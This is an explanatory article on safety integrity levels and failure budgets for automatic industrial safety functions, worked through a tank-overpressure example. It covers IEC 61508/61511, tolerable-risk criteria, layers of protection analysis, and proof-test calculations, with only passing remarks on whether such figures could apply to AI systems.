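# Safety integrity levels and failure budgets for automatic safety functions

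## What is an automatic safety function, and what does its integrity level promise?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic equipment that steps in when an industrial process becomes dangerous. Chemical plants, power stations, ships and railways all rely on such equipment. A safety instrumented function is a single protective action, running from the sensor that detects the danger through the logic that evaluates it to the valve or circuit breaker that ends it. A safety instrumented system is the equipment that carries out one or more of these functions. Plant owners let the functions shut down machinery without human approval, provided engineers first show that each one fails no more often than a stated figure. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, govern how engineers set the figure and show that a design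 meets it. Whether such figures could also limit what AI systems do without human approval is an open question, and much of the answer depends on what makes them work in a plant.

### One tank, one valve

A tank receives liquid through an inlet pipe, and an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range. If that system fails and the inlet stays open, the pressure climbs and the tank may eventually burst. The plant therefore has a separate safety instrumented function, made up of a pressure sensor on the tank, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a shutdown valve in the inlet pipe. When the reading passes the limit, the logic unit closes the valve. The process industry calls the time available to reach safety the process safety time, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). For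 this tank, that time is shorter than a person would need to notice an alarm, work out what it means and respond, so no operator confirms the command.

Designers write down in advance what the function may do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1 (2003)* (2009), which reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511-1 (since replaced by a 2016 edition), lists what this specification must include. For the tank, the trigger is a pressure reading above a set value, the trip point. The action is closing one valve, with a criterion for success such as how tightly the valve must shut. The safe state, a condition of the plant in which the feared event cannot happen, is an isolated tank with nothing flowing in. The response time is how long the whole chain may take, and it must fit within the process safety time. The specification also records how often the designers expect the function to have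 to act, how often staff will test it, how many needless shutdowns are acceptable, and how staff end a bypass, which is a deliberate disabling of the function.

This leaves the function with very little authority, meaning the set and number of actions it may take without prior human approval. It can close one valve but cannot reopen it. Under the 2003 text, the system must hold the safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise. Staff also need a manual way to trigger the shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not run through the logic unit.

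The tank is an easy case because stopping the inflow does little besides interrupt production. Some processes are safe only under continuous control, so switching everything off does not make them safe. Several functions can also create a new hazard together even when each reaches its own safe state, for instance when many vessels relieve into the same flare at once. Designers have to define such combinations beforehand too.

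### Demands, modes and the four levels

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. For the tank, a demand occurs when the control valve sticks and drives the pressure to the trip point. Engineers measure the function's reliability differently depending on how often demands occur, and IEC 61508 distinguishes three modes of operation.

In low-demand mode, the function has to act no more than once a year on average. In high-demand mode, it has to act more often. In continuous mode, the function is part of normal operation, as in many machinery and railway signalling systems (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). If a continuous function fails dangerously, the hazardous event follows almost immediately because no separate demand is needed. The tank's assumed rate of one demand a year is exactly on the boundary between low and high demand. It counts as low-demand under NTNU's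 definition, which includes exactly one demand a year, but not under Lundteigen's, which requires less than one.

A low-demand function is idle nearly all the time, so it can be broken for months with no visible effect. Engineers therefore measure how likely it is to be broken when a demand arrives, using the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Despite its name, the PFD does not depend on whether a demand occurs. It is the probability that the function is unable to act at a given moment, which engineers average over the period between tests. An average PFD of 0.01 means that the function is out of order, on average, 1% of the time.

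When demands are frequent, one will probably occur before anybody can repair a broken function or stop the process. Engineers therefore measure how often dangerous failures occur per hour. This measure is abbreviated PFH, from its older name, "probability of failure per hour".

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, each covering a factor of ten on these scales.

| Level | PFD, low-demand mode | Factor by which the function reduces the event frequency | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH), high-demand and continuous modes |
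|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The third column is one divided by the PFD and applies only to low-demand functions. The hourly figures are easier to grasp in years. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour equals about one every 114 years for a single function in constant use.

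The SIL scale has deliberate limits at both ends. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, does not cover systems that can meet the tolerable risk on their own with less than SIL 1 performance. It also allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single system. A note describes these lower limits as what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, and adds that simple designs may do better. For process plants, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 tells designers who arrive at SIL 4 to consider changing the process or adding other protection, because such performance is so hard to sustain over the life of a plant. Railway signalling does use SIL 4 functions because, as Lundteigen explains, few other systems are available there to help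 reduce the risk.

### What the figure means for the tank

The basic relation for a low-demand function is a multiplication:

frequency of the hazardous event = demand rate × PFD

With one demand a year and a PFD of 0.01, the function fails to close the inlet before the tank's pressure passes the trip point an average of 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years. Without the function, the pressure would pass the trip point with the inlet still open every year. Whether the tank then bursts depends on its other protection, such as a relief valve.

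If events occur at random, on average once in a hundred years per tank, a tank that operates for twenty years has roughly an 18% chance of at least one. A company with a hundred such tanks should expect an average of one event a year. Engineers therefore derive the required PFD from the event frequency the plant can tolerate, rather than picking a level that sounds strict.

In low-demand mode, an integrity level sets the ratio of hazardous events to demands, not the frequency of events. If better process control cuts demands to one in ten years, the same sensor, logic unit and valve, at the same level, now let through one event in a thousand years. If control gets worse, events become more frequent even though the safety equipment hasn't changed. Anyone who relies on the level therefore also relies on an estimate of the demand rate, which depends on the plant rather than the safety function.

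A PFD of exactly 0.01 is the lowest value in the SIL 1 band, so a designer who needs SIL 2 has to achieve a PFD below 0.01.

The multiplication assumes that a demand is a brief shock. That is reasonable for closing a valve, but a fire pump has to start and then keep running until the fire is out. In NTNU's example, the pump fails to start with probability 0.02. It breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per hour while running, and fires last three hours on average, which adds 0.03 for a total of 0.05. With a fire every 20 years, the pump fails to put one out once in 400 years, whereas the simple formula, which counts only failures to start, would give once in 1,000 years.

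### The ways in which it can fail

Failures of the tank's equipment differ greatly in their effect on the PFD. If the sensor drifts upward and falsely indicates high pressure, the logic unit closes the valve unnecessarily. Engineers call this a safe failure because it cannot prevent the function from acting. It causes a spurious trip, an activation without a demand, which reduces production.

A dangerous failure disables the function. If the sensor's electronics fail and the logic unit's automatic self-tests detect the loss of signal, this is a dangerous detected failure. An alarm goes off, so staff know that the tank has lost its protection. For a function without a spare channel, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 then requires the plant either to bring the process to a safe state or to repair the fault within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. During the repair, other measures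 must provide at least as much risk reduction as the function did.

Now suppose that the shutdown valve has seized after standing open for months. The sensor and logic unit work correctly, and no self-test moves the valve. This is a dangerous undetected failure, which stays hidden until a demand comes or staff carry out a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal such faults. Engineers write its rate as λDU. Undetected failures tend to account for most of the PFD of a function like the tank's, because they can persist for most of a test interval, whereas staff can start repairing a detected failure straight away.

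All these examples are random hardware failures, which come from wear and degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will seize, but a large population of similar valves seizes at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or procedure. If an engineer specifies a trip point above the pressure at which the tank bursts, the function will fail on every demand, even if every component works. Testing against the specified trip point will not reveal the mistake. Only a change to the design or procedure removes a systematic failure.

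The standards treat random and systematic failures very differently, which affects what the integrity level promises. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards defines safety integrity to cover every cause of failure that leads to an unsafe state, including systematic ones. Yet a note to its definition of random failure says that systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be predicted". The draft third edition from IEC states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows engineers to claim the target figure for a function if they have met all the standard's requirements. So the PFD of 0.01 is in part a calculation about hardware and in part a claim that careful work has made mistakes rare enough to ignore. Engineers can check the calculation against field data, but they mostly cannot check the claim that way.

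### A property of the whole function

Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* reproduces the IEC's explanation that a SIL is a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one. Manufacturers sell sensors, logic units and valves with "SIL certificates" issued by independent bodies such as the TÜV companies and exida. The term can mislead, because a certificate can at most establish that a device is suitable for use in functions up to some level.

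A function can miss its target SIL even if each of its parts falls within that SIL's band, because the parts have to share the target PFD. This target is a failure budget, a stated upper limit on failure. If the tank's sensor, logic unit and valve each have a PFD of 0.004, each falls within the SIL 2 band. But the function fails if any of them fails, so the combined PFD is about 0.012, which is SIL 1. A function made of suitable parts also fails to comply if someone has mounted one of them wrongly, an example that the IEC gives in Omron's *Suppliers are quoting that their products conform to IEC 61508*.

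Meeting the budget is one of three requirements. The function's architecture must also satisfy separate rules on how many faults each subsystem can tolerate. These rules restrict designers even where the calculated PFD looks good, because the data and models behind the calculation are uncertain. Finally, the people who specify, build, program and maintain the function must follow working methods that guard against systematic failure and become stricter as the level rises. Lundteigen takes this to be the reason for having levels at all when a PFD would seem to be enough. A probability gives an engineer little guidance on how to write software or organise a review, so the SIL is used to grade that effort.

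### Where the approach came from

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many automation and safety specialists doubted that they were suitable for this use. Lundteigen recounts that these specialists found hardwired relays easier to understand and verify. A software fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. Software was also easy to change, and each change could introduce new faults. There was no accepted practice for writing safety-critical programs. But programmable equipment could diagnose its own faults and handle plants too large and complex for relay logic.

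IEC 61508, first published in 1998, was an attempt to define the conditions under which such equipment was acceptable. It is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, used mainly by manufacturers. A second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the first. IEC 61511 adapts the approach for companies that design and run process plants, usually with devices that are already certified. The IEC withdrew the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) in 2016, when the second came out. That second edition, with a 2017 amendment, was still current in the set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026.

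The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third edition is close. National committees voted on a draft between February and May 2025, and voting on the text of Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026). In mid-November the entry still listed the edition as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected date. One change clarifies how far the standard applies to artificial intelligence.

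## How is the required failure probability chosen?

A company decides how often it can tolerate the hazardous event and estimates how often the event would happen without protection. The ratio of these frequencies gives the risk reduction that all the protection together must achieve. The safety instrumented function is assigned a share of that reduction, which determines its required PFD. The tolerable frequency is partly a moral choice, and the unprotected frequency is often an educated guess.

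### How much risk is tolerable

A risk acceptance criterion is a threshold above which a plant must always reduce the risk. Regulators, industries and companies set these thresholds, but Lundteigen points out that doing so is hard because whoever sets one indirectly accepts some deaths, a difficulty that risk thresholds for AI would share.

The most widely used figures for tolerable risk in Britain come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) summarises them. The risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not expect anyone to spend more on reducing it.

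The limit for workers is much higher than the risk most of them face. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in high-risk groups. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000 a year, which is less than a hundredth of the limit.

Between the two thresholds, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn by the regulator, explains how inspectors judged this at major hazard sites. They compared the cost of a measure with the money value of the harm it would prevent, using about £1.65 million per death avoided (a 2008 figure). The ratio of cost to benefit at which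 a company could refuse a measure was at least 1 and rose with the risk, and the guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10.

Suppose an extra valve would prevent an accident that kills one person every 1,000 years on average. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.02 deaths, a benefit valued at £33,000. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10, the company could refuse to install the valve only if it cost more than £330,000. This threshold would be somewhat higher if the benefits included avoided clean-up costs and asset losses. A plant that meets the upper limit may therefore still have to improve. Inspectors also expected plants to follow established good practice at a minimum, regardless of the estimated risk.

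Accidents that could kill many people at once have a separate criterion. HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it happens more often than once in 5,000 years. The withdrawn guidance extended this limit to other accident sizes by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. On that basis, the limit for ten or more deaths is once in 1,000 years. Stanley and colleagues note that none of these figures is law, although industry has accepted them for many years.

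Other criteria take different forms. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. Lundteigen gives a typical limit of once in 100,000 years for each hazardous event that could cause such a loss. NTNU gives the example of fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that limit equals an annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000.

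### From a person's risk to a target for one event

HSE's limits on individual risk cover all the hazards a person is exposed to, so the risk from any one tank must be below the limit. Companies have to set their own targets for single events, and in the experience of Stanley and colleagues, companies often justify these targets badly or apply them wrongly.

A company might set the target for the tank as follows, using invented figures. It allows the tank to contribute 1 in 100,000 a year to any worker's risk of death, a hundredth of HSE's limit. It estimates that one overpressure in ten bursts the tank and kills anyone nearby, and that a given worker is nearby a tenth of the time. Each overpressure therefore has a 0.01 probability of killing that worker, so the company can tolerate one overpressure every 1,000 years. This target already accounts for the time the worker is away, so the company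 must not count that time again later to justify less protection.

Mistakes at this stage can be as large as a whole integrity level. Stanley and colleagues have seen a tolerable individual risk of 1 in 100,000 reduced to 1 in a million because ten people were exposed. This makes the target ten times too strict, because the limit for each person does not depend on how many others are present. If the number of people matters, the company needs a criterion for group risk. A target that is too strict may lead the company to buy an expensive high-integrity system it does not need, while one that is too lenient leaves people with too little protection.

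### The risk reduction factor

The risk reduction factor is the risk without protection divided by the tolerable risk. When the consequences stay the same, it is a ratio of frequencies:

risk reduction factor = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

In Lundteigen's version of the tank example, the control valve in the outlet closes unexpectedly once a year while material keeps flowing in. She assumes the plant can tolerate an overpressure once in 1,000 years, which gives a factor of 1,000.

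Two protections share this factor. One is the automatic function that closes the inlet. The other is a relief valve, which opens mechanically under pressure and releases the contents to a flare. Lundteigen assigns a factor of 100 to the function and 10 to the relief valve:

1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year

The function therefore needs a PFD of at most 0.01. This value lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so she requires SIL 2, the more conservative option. The relief valve gets no integrity level because functional safety standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical equipment.

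Other splits would give the same total. Without the relief valve, the function would need a PFD of 0.001, the border of SIL 3. If only one overpressure in 10,000 years were tolerable, the designers would have to make the existing protections more reliable or add another. A function's integrity level therefore depends on which other protections the designers rely on.

### Layers of protection analysis

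The calculation above covers one cause of overpressure, but a real tank has several. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds up their contributions in a table. Specialists usually carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) first, going through the plant section by section and asking what could cause deviations such as too much pressure or reversed flow, and what would follow. The serious consequences, their causes and the existing protections then go into the LOPA table.

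In Lundteigen's worked example, the tank starts with one overpressure in 833 years. The rows below use invented inputs that produce the same total.

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Control system | Inlet shutdown function | Relief valve | Modifying conditions | Overpressures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet control valve closes | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Fire heats the tank | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
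| Total | | | | | | 0.0012 |

The whole table concerns one impact event, the accident to be prevented, which here is overpressure with a risk of explosion. Each row begins with an initiating event that could cause the accident, and its estimated frequency. Many companies use standard frequencies based on their own judgement and operating experience, and some estimates come from handbooks of equipment failure rates.

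The next column is for the ordinary control system, which may correct a disturbance before any safety function has to act. Lundteigen allows a value no lower than 0.1, which assumes that the control system fails to correct at least one disturbance in ten. A lower value would treat the control system as more reliable than the weakest SIL 1 function, even though it wasn't designed to the safety standard. If the control system caused the problem or can't influence it, the value is 1, which means no credit. Both rows of the example have a 1.

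The columns for safety instrumented functions contain their PFDs, and the columns for other protections, such as the relief valve, contain their failure probabilities. For each row, the team has to decide whether each protection would help. Closing the inlet does not cool a tank in a fire, so the function that closes it gets a 1 in the row for fire. Modifying conditions are circumstances that make the accident less likely, such as the presence of a rescue team that can keep a fire from spreading. The team must justify a value below 1 for these conditions before entering it.

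The team multiplies across each row and adds the results. In the example, the fire is rare but still matters because only the relief valve protects against it. Including the fire raises the total from one overpressure in 1,000 years to one in 833.

For this analysis, Lundteigen sets a stricter criterion of one overpressure in 10,000 years, and the tank's rate is 12 times that. A new function with a PFD of about 0.083 or lower would meet the criterion. She adds one with a PFD of 0.05, which is only SIL 1. It opens valves to the flare through the plant's emergency shutdown system and reduces the total to 0.00006 a year, or one overpressure in about 16,700 years.

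Lundteigen notes that a plant could instead improve its existing protections. With the inputs above, a better inlet shutdown function would not be enough, because even if it never failed, the fire row would still contribute 0.0002 a year, twice the limit. A list of causes therefore helps in choosing the kind of protection as well as its reliability.

### Risk graphs and fixed minimum levels

A risk graph is a decision diagram for finding an integrity level with less arithmetic. A team chooses categories for how severe the consequences would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could escape, and how often the event would occur without the function. These choices determine a path through the diagram that ends at a level. The method is quick and useful for screening large numbers of functions, but the company first has to calibrate the categories against its tolerable risk.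 Choosing between two neighbouring categories, such as "rarely" and "frequently" present, can shift the result by a whole level.

The Norwegian offshore industry often skips the risk calculation for standard functions. Its guideline GL 070, now in a seventh edition from 2026, contains a list of minimum levels. Havtil (2026), Norway's offshore safety regulator, recommends the guideline alongside the two IEC standards in draft guidance on the design of active safety functions. The fourth edition, Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), includes these requirements:

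| Function | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Close the hydrocarbon inlet to process equipment at high pressure | SIL 1, PFD below 0.02 |
| Close several valves to isolate a section of the process | SIL 1, PFD below 0.04 |
| Detect fire with one detector and send the signals for action | SIL 2 |
| Isolate a production well from the pipework on the platform in an emergency | SIL 3 |

The association set these requirements at what typical designs could achieve, rather than deriving them from tolerable risk. It estimated the designs' PFDs from reliability data supported by industry experience. The function that isolates a well can reach SIL 3 because any one of three valves can shut it in.

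The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association argues that fixed minimum levels save work, make requirements consistent and hold new functions to the standard of similar ones with a satisfactory record. The levels apply only when the assumptions behind them hold. If demands are unusually frequent, or a failure would have far worse consequences than the guideline assumes, the company has to use a risk-based method instead. Even when the assumptions hold, meeting the minimum levels does not show that a platform as a whole meets its risk criteria. The association says the same of levels from LOPA and risk graphs, and calls for a quantitative risk assessment of the whole facility in every case.

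The first entry in the table covers the same kind of function as the tank's inlet shutdown, so the two methods can be compared directly. Lundteigen's calculation gives SIL 2 with a PFD of at most 0.01, while the 2020 guideline requires SIL 1 with a PFD below 0.02. At a PFD of 0.02, with one demand a year and the same relief valve, the tank would have an overpressure once in 500 years, twice the rate allowed in Lundteigen's example. The limits differ by a factor of two, but the difference looks larger because they fall in different levels. The practical difference is also smaller than the labels suggest, because the guideline requires components suitable for SIL 2 in this SIL 1 function.

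### How errors reach the target

An error in the estimated demand rate throws off the required PFD by the same factor. For the tank, with a relief valve that fails one time in ten, the required PFD is 0.01 divided by the number of demands a year. A team that expects one demand every three years gets 0.03 and SIL 1, while a team that expects three a year gets about 0.003 and SIL 2. Both estimates could seem reasonable for a new plant with no operating history.

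British regulators looked at such analyses after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where petrol had overflowed from a storage tank. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), carried out for HSE, recounts that investigators recommended that the industry assess integrity levels systematically, using agreed methods. Concerns about LOPA studies in fuel storage have included the quality of their data and inconsistent treatment of dependencies between initiating events and protection layers.

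Dependencies matter because LOPA multiplies failure probabilities as if the layers were independent. For the tank, multiplication gives a probability of 0.001 that the inlet function and the relief valve are both out of order. If a shared cause, such as a deposit that blocks both connections to the tank, adds another 0.001, overpressures become twice as frequent, although each device on its own looks as reliable as before. In Norway, Havtil's *The Management Regulations* requires "sufficient independence" where a plant needs more than one barrier.

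One defence of the method is that each integrity level covers a factor of ten, so a moderate error often leaves the level unchanged. If the required PFD is equally likely to lie anywhere within its band on a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two gives the wrong level about 30% of the time, one that is wrong by a factor of three about 48% of the time, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten every time.

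This helps protect decisions that depend only on the level, such as how strictly to review the design. It does less to limit accidents, which still become more frequent as the demand rate rises. If the tank's function has a PFD of 0.009 and there are three demands a year instead of one, SIL 2 is still the right level, but an overpressure occurs about once in 370 years instead of once in 1,100. A designer who wants protection from a poor estimate needs a PFD well below the target.

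Operators can also correct the estimated demand rate once the plant is running. GL 070 includes a review of the demand rate among the checks during operation. Nine demands in the tank's first three years would be strong evidence that the assumed rate of one a year was too low. No plant will run long enough to check a target of one overpressure in 1,000 years this way.

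## How do engineers calculate whether a design meets its target?

The tank's inlet shutdown function needs a PFD below 0.01 to reach SIL 2. Engineers can't measure the PFD before the plant runs, so they calculate it from how often each part develops a hidden fault and how long such a fault can last before staff find it.

### From a failure rate to a probability

Take the shutdown valve on its own. Hidden dangerous faults arise in it at a constant rate λDU, and staff carry out a proof test every τ hours. Just after a test, the valve works. The probability that it has failed t hours later is

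F(t) = 1 − e^(−λDU × t) ≈ λDU × t

The approximation is close as long as λDU × t stays below about 0.1. The probability therefore rises in nearly a straight line, from zero after one test to λDU × τ just before the next. Staff then repair any fault they find, and the probability drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a tooth is half its peak:

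PFD ≈ λDU × τ / 2

The lecture notes *Calculation of system reliability metrics* also give the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λDU × τ)) / (λDU × τ). Even when λDU × τ is 0.1, the simple formula overestimates the average by only about 3%, and the error is on the safe side.

Engineers can reach the same result by considering how long a fault lasts. A fault is about equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The tank's valve has an assumed λDU of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives it a 1.75% chance of developing a fault in a year (8,760 hours). If staff test it yearly, a fault lasts six months on average, so the valve is out of order about 0.88% of the time.

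Most proof tests find no faults. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this failure rate goes through about 56 yearly tests before a fault appears. A plant with 25 such components would find a fault roughly every two years.

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, so a valve that has been in service for ten years is no more likely to seize next month than a new one. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, considers this reasonable for electronics. Mechanical parts eventually wear out, but engineers can still treat the rate as constant over a shorter period, recalculate it regularly from operating records, and overhaul or replace the equipment once wear becomes the main cause of failure. The formula also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden fault, that repairs leave the equipment as good as new, and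 that tests and repairs take no time. The failure rate is an estimate from manufacturers, handbooks or plant records.

### The tank narrowly misses its target

For the whole function, engineers add up the PFDs of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve. The sum slightly overstates the total because it counts moments when two parts are broken at once twice, but such moments are rare. With assumed failure rates and a yearly test, the result for the tank is:

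| Part | λDU per hour | PFD | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 19% |
| Logic unit | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 4% |
| Valve | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 | 77% |
| Whole function | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0114 | 100% |

The design's PFD exceeds the limit of 0.01 by 14%, so the design is only SIL 1. With one demand a year, the function would fail to close the inlet about once in 88 years instead of once in 100. A better logic unit would not solve the problem, since even one that never failed would leave a PFD of 0.0110. The valve offers the most room for improvement.

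On the day before the yearly test, the probability that the function is out of order is about 0.023, twice the average. It passes 0.01 roughly 160 days after each test and stays above that value until the next one. The average is still the right figure for estimating accidents if demands are equally likely at any time. But if staff test the tank every spring and most demands come in late winter, when the function is least reliable, the average understates the risk.

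### Testing more often

Halving the test interval halves the PFD. If staff test the whole function every six months, its PFD falls to 0.0057, well within SIL 2. However, the probability of failure at a given moment still exceeds 0.01 for about three weeks before each test.

The integrity level thus depends on the maintenance schedule as well as the equipment. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives the example of a function with a total λDU of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a yearly test, its PFD is 0.007, which is SIL 2. Testing the same equipment every two years raises the PFD to 0.014, which is only SIL 1, so a plant can lose a level by postponing its tests.

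The savings can be large. In another of Green and Bell's examples, a test stops production for eight hours, at a cost of £17,000 an hour. Labour, equipment and transport add about £1,550, bringing the total to about £137,550. If the tank's unit had similar costs, a second test each year would be an expensive way to remove a 14% shortfall.

A partial-stroke test is a cheaper option. Staff or an automatic device move the valve through 10% to 20% of its travel and back, which barely disturbs the process. This can show that the valve has seized, but it cannot show that the valve closes completely or seals tightly. Suppose that a monthly partial-stroke test finds 60% of the tank valve's hidden faults, and the yearly proof test finds the rest. A month has about 730 hours, so the valve's PFD becomes

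0.6 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 730 / 2 + 0.4 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0039

The faults that the monthly test can find now contribute 0.0004, while the others contribute 0.0035. The whole function's PFD is about 0.0066, slightly worse than with six-monthly proof tests, but the plant shuts down for testing only once a year.

### Faults that the proof test misses

These calculations assume a perfect proof test, but IEC 61511 does not. Its 2016 definition, as quoted by Green and Bell, says that repairs after a test should restore the system to an "as new" condition or as close to it as practical.

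Proof-test coverage is the share of hidden dangerous faults that a test finds. Green and Bell list common reasons it falls short of 100%. Staff may test the system under conditions that differ from normal operation, overlook a blockage in the small pipe that connects a pressure sensor to the process, or fail to check that a valve shuts tightly. Lundteigen adds that some faults appear only when many valves close at once and draw on the same hydraulic or air supply, a situation that plants can seldom test.

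Suppose that the yearly test finds 90% of the tank valve's hidden faults. The remaining 10% persist until an overhaul, when staff remove the valve and restore it fully. With an overhaul every ten years, or 87,600 hours, the valve's PFD is

0.9 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 + 0.1 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0166

This is nearly double the original 0.0088. The test misses only a tenth of the valve's faults, but those can last ten times as long, so they add as much to the PFD as all of the faults would if the yearly test caught every one.

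The table compares several testing schedules, assuming perfect tests of the sensor and logic unit. The last column assumes one demand a year.

| Testing schedule | Valve's PFD | Function's PFD | Level | Average time between missed demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test every year | 0.0088 | 0.0114 | SIL 1 | 88 years |
| Perfect test every six months | 0.0044 | 0.0057 | SIL 2 | 176 years |
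| Perfect test every year, partial-stroke test every month | 0.0039 | 0.0066 | SIL 2 | 152 years |
| 90% test every year, overhaul every ten years | 0.0166 | 0.0193 | SIL 1 | 52 years |
| 90% test every six months, overhaul every ten years | 0.0127 | 0.0140 | SIL 1 | 71 years |
| 90% test every six months, overhaul every five years | 0.0083 | 0.0096 | SIL 2 | 104 years |

Testing every six months is no longer enough when the tests are imperfect. Even monthly tests would only reduce the function's PFD to 0.0096, because the faults that the tests miss contribute 0.0088 regardless of test frequency. Two tests a year and an overhaul every five years give the same PFD with far fewer shutdowns.

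The function is again less reliable at the end of the ten years than on average. Its average PFD is about 0.0114 in the first year after an overhaul, the same as with perfect tests, and about 0.027 in the tenth year. The plant's records of yearly tests on the tank would not show this decline, because the tests cannot detect the faults that cause it.

Merten (2025), in *Safety*, gives typical test coverage of 85% to 95% for pressure transmitters, 95% to 99% for logic units and 50% to 95% for valves. He says a manufacturer might claim 65% for a partial-stroke test and 90% for a full-stroke test in its documents. The values assumed for the tank, including the 90%, are therefore plausible, but a valve at the bottom of his range would be much worse. With a yearly test with 50% coverage and an overhaul every ten years, the valve's PFD would be about 0.048.

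Engineers estimate a test's coverage by listing the ways a device can fail and judging which of them the test would reveal. The estimate is valid only if staff carry out the test as described. A functional test in which someone triggers the system and sees the valve close does not confirm the pressure at which the sensor triggers or how tightly the valve shuts. If engineers count these checks in the calculation, the test procedure has to include them.

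The PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a separate term for failures that functional tests do not reveal. Lundteigen shows it alongside the terms for hidden failures that tests do find and for known downtime during repair and testing.

### Self-tests and repair time

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the equipment's automatic self-tests detect:

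diagnostic coverage = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Here λDD is the rate of dangerous detected failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of all dangerous faults that the self-tests detect, while proof-test coverage is the share of the remaining dangerous faults that the proof test finds. If a device has 75% diagnostic coverage and 90% proof-test coverage, both tests miss 2.5% of its dangerous faults.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 includes both kinds of failure in its formulas. For a single channel, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, the PFD is

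PFD = λDU × (τ / 2 + repair time) + λDD × restoration time

An undetected fault lasts on average for half the test interval plus the time to repair it after the test. A detected fault lasts only until staff restore the device. Lundteigen gives the example of a sensor with one undetected and three detected dangerous failures per million hours, a yearly test and an eight-hour repair. An undetected fault then lasts 4,388 hours on average and a detected one eight hours. The PFD is 0.00441, of which detected failures contribute only 0.00002, although they are three times as frequent.

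Suppose self-tests also detect 75% of the dangerous failures in the tank's sensor. Its total dangerous failure rate is then 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, of which the self-tests miss 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. Without self-tests, the sensor would contribute as much as the valve, and the function's PFD would be about 0.018. Raising the coverage from 75% to 90% would reduce the function's PFD from 0.0114 to 0.0101, still just above the limit, because the sensor's self-tests don't detect failures in the valve.

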